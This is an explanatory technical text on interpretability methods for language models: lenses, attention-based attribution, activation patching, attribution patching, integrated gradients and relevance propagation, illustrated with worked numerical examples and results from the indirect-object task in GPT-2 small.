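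Direct contributions also add up only in logits. For probabilities, *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) credits each layer with the integral of the output's gradient along the straight line from the previous layer's vector to its own. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this integral equals the difference between the two layers' lens probabilities, so the credits add up exactly to the total change. The credits depend on which layers the user includes, because a skipped layer's credit goes to the next included layer above it. They also exclude a layer's effects through later blocks.

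A more basic problem is that the logit lens assumes every layer represents the coming answer in the same way as the final layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this assumption often fails. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token for more than half of the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions over a large body of text differed from the model's average final predictions by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different size differed by 0.0068 bits.

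Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the vector through a learned linear map and offset:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The tuned lens uses an affine map for each layer, with $A_l$ and $b_l$ trained to match the model's final predictions while the model itself stays frozen. Training on these predictions rather than on correct answers makes the map less likely to learn information the model doesn't contain. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. Removing directions that strongly affected the tuned lens's output also tended to affect the model's output.

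Because the tuned lens adds a linear map, its score is no longer a running total of direct contributions. A high score for "Paris" at layer 10 shows that a linear map can predict the final answer from the vector there, even if the vector has no component along the "Paris" direction yet.

### Adding size to attention weights

Attention weights show where a head copies from, but not how much it copies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed multiplying the weight by the length of the vector that the head would copy at a weight of 1, $a_{ij}\lVert x_j W_{OV}\rVert$. We can compare this product with the direct contribution using an invented head at the last token of the France prompt. For simplicity, we assume that the answer direction has length 1 and the normalisation factor is 1.

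| Source token | Attention weight | Length at full weight | Weighted length | Cosine with answer direction | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| capital | 0.10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| of | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| is | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

Attention weights rank "The" first. Weighted lengths correct that mistake but rank "capital" first, because they include everything the head copies, whether or not it is relevant to the answer. They also can't be negative, so they can't show that a token counted against "Paris".

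The correction matters in BERT, an older model that processes text in both directions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that punctuation and the special token separating two passages received very large attention weights, but the vectors copied from them were short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. Much like with the attention sinks described earlier, the head was attending to tokens with little to copy. Vectors from common words were also shorter than those from rare ones, which the weights alone did not show.

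Scores for a single layer still refer to columns rather than words. Attention rollout tries to trace them back to the prompt. As Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, describe the procedure, it averages the attention weights over heads in each layer to get a matrix $A_l$, mixes this equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent what stays in the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

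$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1 + I)$$

The last row of $R$ gives a score for each input token. GlobEnc follows the same idea but uses vector lengths, while DecompX keeps a separate vector for each input token and carries it through every layer, including the feed-forward blocks. These summaries follow *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025), which used both methods to shorten prompts. Rollout and GlobEnc measure only size. DecompX also measures size if the last step takes the length of each final vector, but it gives a signed contribution if that step projects each vector onto the answer direction.

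More elaborate propagation doesn't guarantee better scores. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing token embeddings and measuring the probability of the correct next token. Each method's score is the probability that remains with only the top-ranked tokens, minus the probability that remains without them, aggregated over different numbers of tokens. DePass, in the table, also carries decomposed vectors forward.

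| Method | Factual recall | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |

Rollout did worse than plain averaging on all three tasks, and worse than chance on factual recall. One likely reason is that the first token attends only to itself, so any score that reaches it during the multiplication stays there. If every later position gave the first token a weight of 0.6 in each of 32 layers, only about 0.001% of the score would end up on other tokens.

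### Size and direction across models

The clearest evidence that size and direction are separate comes from a comparison of models with each other. Chlenski and colleagues wanted to know whether an open model can stand in for a closed one that outsiders can't inspect. They deleted one sentence at a time from prompts asking a true-or-false question about a passage, and recorded the change $\Delta z$ in the final normalised vector. The resulting change in the logit difference between "true" and "false" is

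$$\Delta \ell = \lVert \Delta z \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert \cos(\Delta z, w)$$

Since $\lVert w \rVert$ is fixed for a given model, only the size of the response and its alignment with the answer direction can vary. For a representative pair of models, the sizes agreed closely ($r^2 = 0.86$) but the alignments did not ($r^2 = 0.20$). Over all ten pairs of open models, the median $r^2$ was 0.84 for size and 0.20 for alignment. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median for alignment to 0.02.

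The same sentences can therefore disturb two models' internal states the most, even when different sentences support each model's answer. Changes in the normalisation factor amounted to 6% to 16% of the direct change and opposed it about half the time. The intervention removed text from the prompt, so it doesn't show how the models would respond to changes in a single activation.

In a logit lens analysis of the five open models, the change in the residual vector from deleting a sentence reached nearly its full size within the first tenth of the layers. But the part of that change along the answer direction stayed small for the first half of the model, then grew by a factor of ten to a hundred over the last 30% of layers.

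Attention weights agreed across models even better than response sizes did, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another model's deletion effects. The good results for average attention on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came from a different kind of test. Jantsch and colleagues needed only to rank tokens within one prompt, while Chlenski and colleagues compared signed effects across thousands of prompts, and an attention weight can't indicate whether a sentence pushed the model toward "true" or "false".

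## How is the causal effect of an activation measured?

A direct contribution leaves out everything a component does through later blocks. To include those effects, researchers intervene: they overwrite an activation partway through a run, let the model compute the remaining layers as usual, and compare the new output with the original. If $y$ is the logit difference on prompt $x$, the effect of setting activation $A$ to the value $a'$ is

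$$\Delta = y(x \mid \text{do}(A = a')) - y(x)$$

where "do" means that $A$ takes this value whatever the earlier layers computed. McGrath and colleagues call this the total effect. Measuring it involves no approximation, but the result only applies to one particular replacement.

### Choosing the replacement value

Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on "The capital of France is", 1 on "The capital of Italy is", and 4 on average over many prompts, and that raising its activation by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". On the France prompt, setting the activation to zero lowers the difference by 5, setting it to the average lowers it by 1, and copying in the value from the Italy prompt lowers it by 4. All three results are correct, but each measures the effect of the activation relative to a different baseline.

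| Procedure | Replacement value | Run that receives it | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Original prompt | Does the output depend on this activation at all, including the part that never changes? |
| Mean ablation | Average over a set of prompts | Original prompt | Does it matter how this activation differs from its average? |
| Resample ablation | Value from a randomly chosen prompt | Original prompt | Does it matter that the activation came from this prompt? |
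| Patching, corrupted into clean ("noising") | Value from a matched prompt with a different answer | Clean prompt | Is this activation necessary for the answer? |
| Patching, clean into corrupted ("denoising") | Value from the clean prompt | Matched prompt with a different answer | Is this activation sufficient to bring the answer back? |

Zero has no special meaning for most activations. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out that later components may rely on an activation's average value as a constant, much as we saw with massive activations. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead.

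A mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the prompts it averages over, so the choice of prompts determines what it removes. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice. Averaging over such sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which is part of what the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template so that each position kept its grammatical role.

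Resampling is useful because the model actually produced the replacement value on some prompt, but the measured effects are noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts each time, and the effects varied substantially from one replacement to the next.

### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching uses a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, describes it as an experiment with two prompts and three runs. With invented numbers for our example, the runs are:

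1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The capital of France is", and save its activations. The logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" is +4.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The capital of Italy is". The difference is −4.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run. The difference is now +2.

The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

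$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 0.75$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. Recovery can also be negative or exceed 1.

A recovery of 0.5 can be misleading, because a patch that damages the model so badly that it favours neither city also moves the logit difference from −4 to 0. Checking the two logits separately would show whether this had happened.

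Tools also normalise the effect differently. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' responses, divides by the original preference alone, so a score of 1.0 means the patch eliminated the preference. A patch into the clean run that lowers the difference from +4 to 0 would therefore score 1.0, even though it covers only half the gap between our two prompts.

Patching finds only activations that depend on what differs between the two prompts. Both of our prompts ask for a capital, so an activation that represents "the answer is a capital city" has nearly the same value in both runs. Its recovery will be near zero even if the model can't answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this selectivity the method's main advantage over ablation, because a researcher can vary one property and hold the others fixed.

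### Sufficiency and necessity

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests sufficiency. The rest of the run starts from the prompt with the wrong country, so if one patch brings back "Paris", that activation carries enough information to produce the answer, given everything the two prompts share. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests necessity. If "Paris" disappears even though the rest of the run started from the correct prompt, the model needed the original activation to produce the answer.

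The two tests can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the head's output, the embedding of either word or the neuron breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary, but only the neuron is sufficient by itself. Restoring only the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves a random word where "Peace" should be.

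The neuron passes the test because its saved activation comes from a run in which everything before it was clean. A late component with high recovery may therefore just be passing on the result of many earlier steps.

### A full sweep: the indirect-object task

These methods are best known for their use on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the usual target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues studied this task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

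They worked backward from the output with path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes, such as from one head to the logits without passing through any other head. Their explanation involves 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to reduce the last token's attention to "John". Heads called "name movers" then attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

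In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) repeated the localisation at every layer and position, using 30 pairs of prompts with the same structure but different names. In each patched run, Munigety restored the clean residual vector entering one of the 12 layers at one of 15 positions and recorded the recovery, for a total of 180 runs per pair and 5,400 overall. (The example has 14 tokens, so the fifteenth position is presumably a start-of-text token.)

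The resulting heat map has one column per position and one row per layer, and colour shows recovery. Recovery is zero by design in the columns to the left of the first changed name, because the two runs are identical there. In the bottom row, it can differ from zero only in the columns of the changed names, because no attention block has moved information between positions yet.

The rest depends on the model, and Munigety reports three patterns:

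- The column for "Mary" has positive recovery at every layer.
- The column for "John" is strongly negative in early layers and fades by the middle of the model.
- The last token becomes the active site for the prediction by layers 10 and 11.

A long bright strip above "Mary" shows only that the name is still in the residual stream at that position and that later layers can still read it from there. It doesn't show that each of those layers does something with the name. Each cell comes from a separate experiment, and the recoveries in a column can't be added together. The places where recovery falls in one column and rises in another are more informative, because attention heads in the layers between must have moved the information.

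The shift to the last token fits what is known about individual heads. When Munigety patched the heads one at a time at the last token, head 9 in layer 9 produced the largest recovery. Its output first appears in row 10 because each row shows the vector entering a layer, with layers numbered from 0. The study repeated the test with new places and objects, and again with a reworded sentence.

| Head | Original prompts | New places and objects | Reworded sentence | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
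|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | +1.02 | +1.07 | +0.96 | Name mover |
| Layer 9, head 6 | +0.32 | +0.33 | +0.30 | Name mover |
| Layer 10, head 0 | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.13 | Name mover |
| Layer 10, head 7 | −0.54 | −0.58 | −0.54 | Negative name mover |

The first head alone recovers slightly more than the whole gap. The other 143 heads can still matter, because the first head's saved output already contains the result of earlier steps, and the recoveries of different heads need not add up to 100%. The negative value for head 7 in layer 10 means that restoring it pushes the output away from "Mary". Munigety calls it a backup head, but the 2022 label fits better, since a backup head should help the right answer.

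The negative cells above "John" are harder to explain. Munigety attributes them to the heads that suppress the repeated name, but there may be a simpler explanation. Suppose the corrupted prompt has Tom and Dan in place of Mary and John. Restoring only the first "John" gives the model something like "When Tom and John went to the shop, Dan gave a drink to". "John" now appears only once, which makes it a plausible answer, so its logit rises and the logit difference falls.

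### What the prompt pair leaves out

A sweep with another kind of prompt pair could produce a different map of the same task. Wang and colleagues found that the suppressing heads rely on two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and that the position matters more. They then patched the heads that supply the position signal. When the replacement outputs came from sentences where that signal was altered, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the suppressing heads themselves. When the outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the drop was under 8% as large.

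Munigety's prompt pairs changed the names but kept their order, so the position signal was the same in both runs and the sweep could not have found the part of the mechanism that uses it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several kinds of corrupted prompt. For this task, they suggest replacing the names, swapping which name is repeated, and reversing the order of the names, each of which traces a different property.

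### Redundant components

Interventions on single activations can also miss components that have the same effect. If a model's output is $\max(E, F)$ and $E = F = 2$, setting either one to zero leaves the output at 2, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Removing one unit at a time would therefore show no effect, although the output depends entirely on these two units.

Restoring units works better in this case because, if both start at zero, restoring either one brings the output back to 2. For $\min(E, F)$, where both units are needed, removing units works better.

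| Output, with $E = F = 2$ | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(E, F)$ | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| $\min(E, F)$ | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| $E + F$ | −2 | −4 | +2 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these OR, AND and ADDER gates. They prove that corrupting a clean run finds every part of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, while restoring a corrupted run finds every part of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. Most automated methods for finding circuits only corrupt clean runs, so they tend to miss redundancy. Running both and comparing the results distinguishes the three types if the cutoffs for counting a part as important match. Otherwise, some ADDER gates look like AND or OR gates. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for one function, and AND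 gates typically joined paths for different functions that were all needed.

The table also shows that the effect of $E$ depends on $F$. In the first row, removing $E$ doesn't change the output while $F$ is 2, but lowers it by 2 once $F$ is 0. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) proves that an ordinary patching effect includes such interactions as well as the component's own effect. The interactions grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activation. They are negligible if the model is almost linear between the two, which is a reason to use prompt pairs that differ only slightly.

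### Self-repair

In real models, later components can change what they do after an intervention. Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once and expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Eight other heads, most of which had not played this role before, then had the largest direct influence on the answer.

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit when a component is ablated, minus the change in that component's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. For the middle layers of McGrath and colleagues' model, the compensation was about 70% of the loss. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.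 But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

The word "repair" suggests a purpose that may not exist. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both changes, so the logit falls by only 0.3 because the later block no longer cancels part of the head's contribution. Another part of the effect, perhaps 30% by Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, comes from the change in the final normalisation factor.

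Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair will seldom hide the most important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. But on individual tokens, the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's whole direct contribution, so the effect measured on a single prompt is a poor guide to what the head normally does.

Removing components in groups helps, although nobody can test every group. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the heads removed were random groups or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found groups whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even this unusually thorough explanation was incomplete.

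### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying only the first neuron's value into the second run gives (1, 1), outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching individual coordinates often enough will produce such states for most shapes of the activation region. They also measure this divergence for three common types of intervention.

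Such a mismatch is harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on real text. The intervention may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Corrupting a prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, an older method used for causal tracing of facts, can cause related problems. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports that noise made head 10 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small look harmful on the indirect-object task, although that head normally helps by detecting the repeated name. The noise had largely disrupted the head's attention pattern. Swapping the names instead did not make the head look harmful.

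Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often hidden pathways explain a successful intervention. They recorded the normal range of each later feed-forward neuron, reran the patched model with the neurons held within those ranges, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. They tested GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to seven billion parameters. When patching a whole residual vector succeeded, neurons outside their normal range never accounted for more than a typical logit difference.

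This is reassuring, but the test can miss some hidden pathways. When the researchers planted pathways in the same models, the test detected 80–94% of the misleading successes if the pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% if every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. Interventions that a researcher optimises to change the answer are riskier than copied activations. When Liu and Chen trained such interventions on models with planted pathways that pushed single neurons out of range, 81–100% of the successes on a pronoun task ran mainly through the planted pathway.

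### One run per activation

The other drawback is the amount of computation required. Munigety's experiments took about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor, but GPT-2 small is tiny and the prompts were short. Patching each head separately at every position would take 2,160 runs per pair instead of 180. Patching every residual vector in an 80-layer model with a 1,000-token prompt would take 80,000 runs. Patching individual features would take even more, because there are far more features than heads or residual vectors.

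Those figures cover only one activation at a time. Arora and colleagues note that fully accounting for $n$ interacting components would require intervening on every subset, which takes $2^n$ runs. For the 180 cells in the indirect-object grid, that is about $10^{54}$ runs. To save runs, researchers start with whole residual vectors or use attribution patching, which estimates all the single effects at once from gradients.

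## How do gradients estimate the effect of every activation at once?

Gradients let us estimate the effect of every activation without running the model once for each. We compute how steeply the output rises or falls with each activation, then extrapolate from that slope. The slope, or gradient, is the change in the logit difference per unit of change in an activation, for a very small change. Backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train networks, computes the gradients for all activations in one backward pass. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, using the slopes from each layer to compute those for the layer below. Each slope therefore accounts for every route from an activation to the output, including the routes through later blocks that direct contributions leave out.

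### From a slope to an effect

Let $g$ be the slope at an activation's actual value $a$. If the output changed along a straight line, setting the activation to $a'$ would give

$$y(a') \approx y(a) + g\,(a' - a)$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. For zero ablation, $a' = 0$, so the estimated drop in the logit difference is $g\,a$, a score called gradient × activation. With another baseline $a_0$, the score is $g\,(a - a_0)$.

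Attribution patching takes its baseline from a second prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a fast approximation to activation patching, and it's easy to confuse the two names. For the France and Italy prompts, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The capital of France is", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The capital of Italy is", and save those activations too.
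3. Run one backward pass from the logit difference on the corrupted prompt, and save the slope at every activation.
4. For each activation, subtract the corrupted value from the clean one and multiply by the slope.

The last step is a single line of code in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). In the previous section's example, a unit had an activation of 5 on the France prompt and 1 on the Italy prompt, and each increase of 1 in its activation added 1 to the logit difference. Its score is (5 − 1) × 1 = 4, which matches the measured effect because the logit difference changed linearly with that unit's activation.

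These steps estimate the effect of patching clean activations into the corrupted run. To estimate the reverse, we take the slopes from the clean run and multiply each by the corrupted activation minus the clean one. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses this version.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. Patching every attention head at each of 100 token positions in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as many. Nanda concedes that this comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch larger units first and split up only the important ones. But the saving is even larger for small units such as neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

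Both papers recommend using the scores to choose candidates and then patching the highest-scoring ones. Patching exposes overestimates, so they do little harm. Underestimates are worse, because nobody will check an activation with a score near zero.

### Filling the grid

A cell of the grid holds a vector, so its score is the sum of the products for all its coordinates:

$$s = \sum_k \left(a_k^{\text{clean}} - a_k^{\text{corrupted}}\right) g_k$$

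Within a layer, these scores add up. The score of an attention block is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's total score is the sum of its scores at each position. We can't add scores from different layers this way, because a head in layer 7 may affect the output through a head in layer 8, and both scores would then include the same effect.

In a grid of residual vectors, replacing any entire row of the corrupted run with clean vectors would make the model produce the clean output. The scores in each row should therefore add up to roughly the same total, the gap between the two prompts' logit differences. A grid can show that the score moves from the "France" column to the "is" column at some depth, but it can't show that one row as a whole matters more than another. If a row's sum is far from the gap, the straight-line approximation has failed for that row.

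When clean activations are patched into the corrupted run, a positive score means restoring the activation should move the output toward "Paris", and a negative score means it should move the output away from it. The signs are reversed when corrupted activations are patched into the clean run. In gradient × activation with a baseline of zero, a positive score means the activation supports the answer.

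Some researchers add up absolute values instead. Suppose a cell's vector changes by (1, 1) between the prompts and the slopes are (3, −2.5). The signed sum, 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, estimates the effect of replacing the vector. The absolute sum is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, which doesn't estimate the effect of any replacement we would make. The absolute sum also depends on the choice of axes. If we describe the same vectors with axes turned by 45 degrees, it falls from 5.5 to 0.5, while the signed sum stays at 0.5.

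Absolute values are better justified when taken after summing over the coordinates. Kramár and colleagues average them over prompt pairs so that a component that pushes toward the answer on some prompts and away from it on others still gets a high score. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the connections between components, called edges, and keep those with the highest absolute scores. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that ranking by signed scores would discard components that work against the answer, such as the negative name mover in the indirect-object task.

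In the version described in *Beyond Patching* (2026), a component's score is the sum of the absolute scores of its edges. A component with several strong edges can therefore rank high even if the effects of those edges cancel.

### When the slope is misleading

Suppose the logit difference is $0.05A + 3B + \min(C, 2)$, with $A = 10$, $B = 1$ and $C = 6$, for a total of 5.5.

| Unit | Activation | Slope | Gradient × activation | Drop if set to zero | Integrated gradients from zero |
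|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Activation size ranks the units in the order A, C, B, while ablation ranks them B, C, A. Gradient × activation gives the right values for A and B but zero for C, because C is saturated, meaning its effect has levelled off, as in the similar formula in the first section.

Saturation can also make a score too high. Suppose C is 6 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt. Restoring C to 6 raises the output by 1, but attribution patching uses the slope at C = 1 and predicts an increase of 5. It predicts no change if it uses the slope from the clean run.

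In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for individual heads and for most attention and feed-forward blocks, but poor for whole residual vectors and for the first feed-forward block. Replacing a whole residual vector is a large change, and linear estimates are less accurate for large changes. The first feed-forward block in this model acts largely as an extension of the embedding table, so its output depends on which of about 50,000 tokens is present. There is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between two tokens.

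### Integrated gradients

One remedy is to average the slope over the whole path from the baseline to the actual value:

$$\text{IG} = (a - a_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\bigl(a_0 + \alpha(a - a_0)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

As C rises from 0 to 6, the gradient with respect to C is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average gradient is 1/3, and 6 × 1/3 = 2, which matches the ablation result.

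In practice, we take the slope at a limited number of evenly spaced points. For C, five points give 1.2, ten give 1.8 and a hundred give 1.98. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed the method for a network's inputs in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and expected it to take 20 to 300 gradient computations.

The scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the table, they add up to 5.5, while the gradient × activation scores add up to only 3.5.

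Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, if the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched on, gives each input 0.5. Ablating either input lowers the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring their answer to the Shapley one is somewhat subjective.

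They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

Inside a language model, we also have to choose which activations to move along the path. If we move one activation and hold the others at its layer fixed, the integral exactly equals the effect of patching that activation. But computing the integral takes many runs, while patching takes only one.

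Layer integrated gradients changes all the activations in one layer together. Each row of the grid then adds up to the difference between the two outputs, apart from the error from using a limited number of points. Each layer requires its own path, so the amount of computation grows with the number of layers.

Hanna and colleagues avoid that extra computation by blending only the input embeddings of the two prompts. They run the model on blends in five proportions and average the gradients at each activation, so one set of runs covers all layers. They report that interpolating between component outputs instead was slower and worked about equally well. The blends don't correspond to real text, since no token lies halfway between "France" and "Italy", so these runs may produce internal states that no prompt would. Completeness also no longer holds exactly at the inner layers, because activations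 there don't move in a straight line when the embeddings do.

Averaging over blends also allows targets that ordinary attribution patching can't use, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. This distance is zero in the unpatched run and can never be negative, so every slope there is zero, but the slopes are generally nonzero on blended prompts.

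### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching ranks some important activations too low. Their method, AtP\*, has a separate fix for each.

The first fix concerns attention weights. A head computes them by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, then applying a softmax, which saturates when one position gets nearly all the weight. Suppose a head divides its attention between "France" and one other token, and the score for "France" is higher by 6, giving it a weight of 0.998. A patched key that lowers the score by 8 would reduce the weight to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the drop is only 0.02.

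AtP\* recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key to get the true change in the attention weights, then multiplies this change by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. It still uses a linear approximation, but only for the part of the model after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other fix is for activations whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose an activation adds 5 to the logit difference directly but also causes a later layer to subtract 4.5. The true effect is 0.5. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the total comes out as 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, and the activation looks unimportant. Partial compensation like this is common, as the earlier results on self-repair showed.

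GradDrop, the part of AtP\* that deals with cancellation, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's blocks. In a 12-layer model, the estimate is 5 when the gradient is zeroed at the compensating layer, 0 at the activation's own layer, and 0.05 at each of the other ten. GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, which gives 5.5 / 11 = 0.5. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the score is no longer close to zero. Taking absolute values also removes the score's sign.

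In Pythia-12B, the evidence for this explanation was good but incomplete. Among the worst misses that GradDrop corrected, two neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

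### Relevance propagation

Normalisation can cause an even more extreme failure. The final normalisation removes the length of the residual vector, so rescaling the vector doesn't change the logits, and the slope in the vector's own direction is zero. For the final residual vector at the last position, gradient × activation is this slope times the vector's length, so the score is zero even though the model computes its whole answer from that vector. If we treat the normalisation factor as a constant, the score becomes $w \cdot x/\rho$, which is the full logit difference.

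Layer-wise relevance propagation applies similar changes throughout the network. It starts with the output value, called relevance, and passes it down layer by layer. At each step it divides the relevance among a layer's inputs according to their contributions, trying to keep the total the same. In a transformer, most of this amounts to an ordinary backward pass in which certain quantities count as constants. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use these rules:

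| Part of the model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the scaling factor constant |
| Nonlinear function | Replace its slope with the ratio of its output to its input |
| Multiplication of two lists, as in Llama-style blocks | Give each list half the relevance |
| Matrix multiplication | Use the ordinary gradient |

Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the resulting coefficients by the difference in activations between the two prompts. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

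The rule for nonlinear functions helps with saturation. At $C = 6$, the ratio of output to input is 2/6, and 6 × 2/6 = 2, which is the correct result without averaging over a path. But this works because the baseline is zero. If C were 3 on the second prompt, the estimated change would be (3 − 6) × 2/6 = −1, but the true change would be 0 because $\min(C, 2)$ equals 2 on both prompts. RelP uses differences between prompts, so its accuracy has to be tested experimentally.

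Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models. For four of those models, the table lists each method's correlation with the measured effects to two decimals, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual vectors | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
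| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

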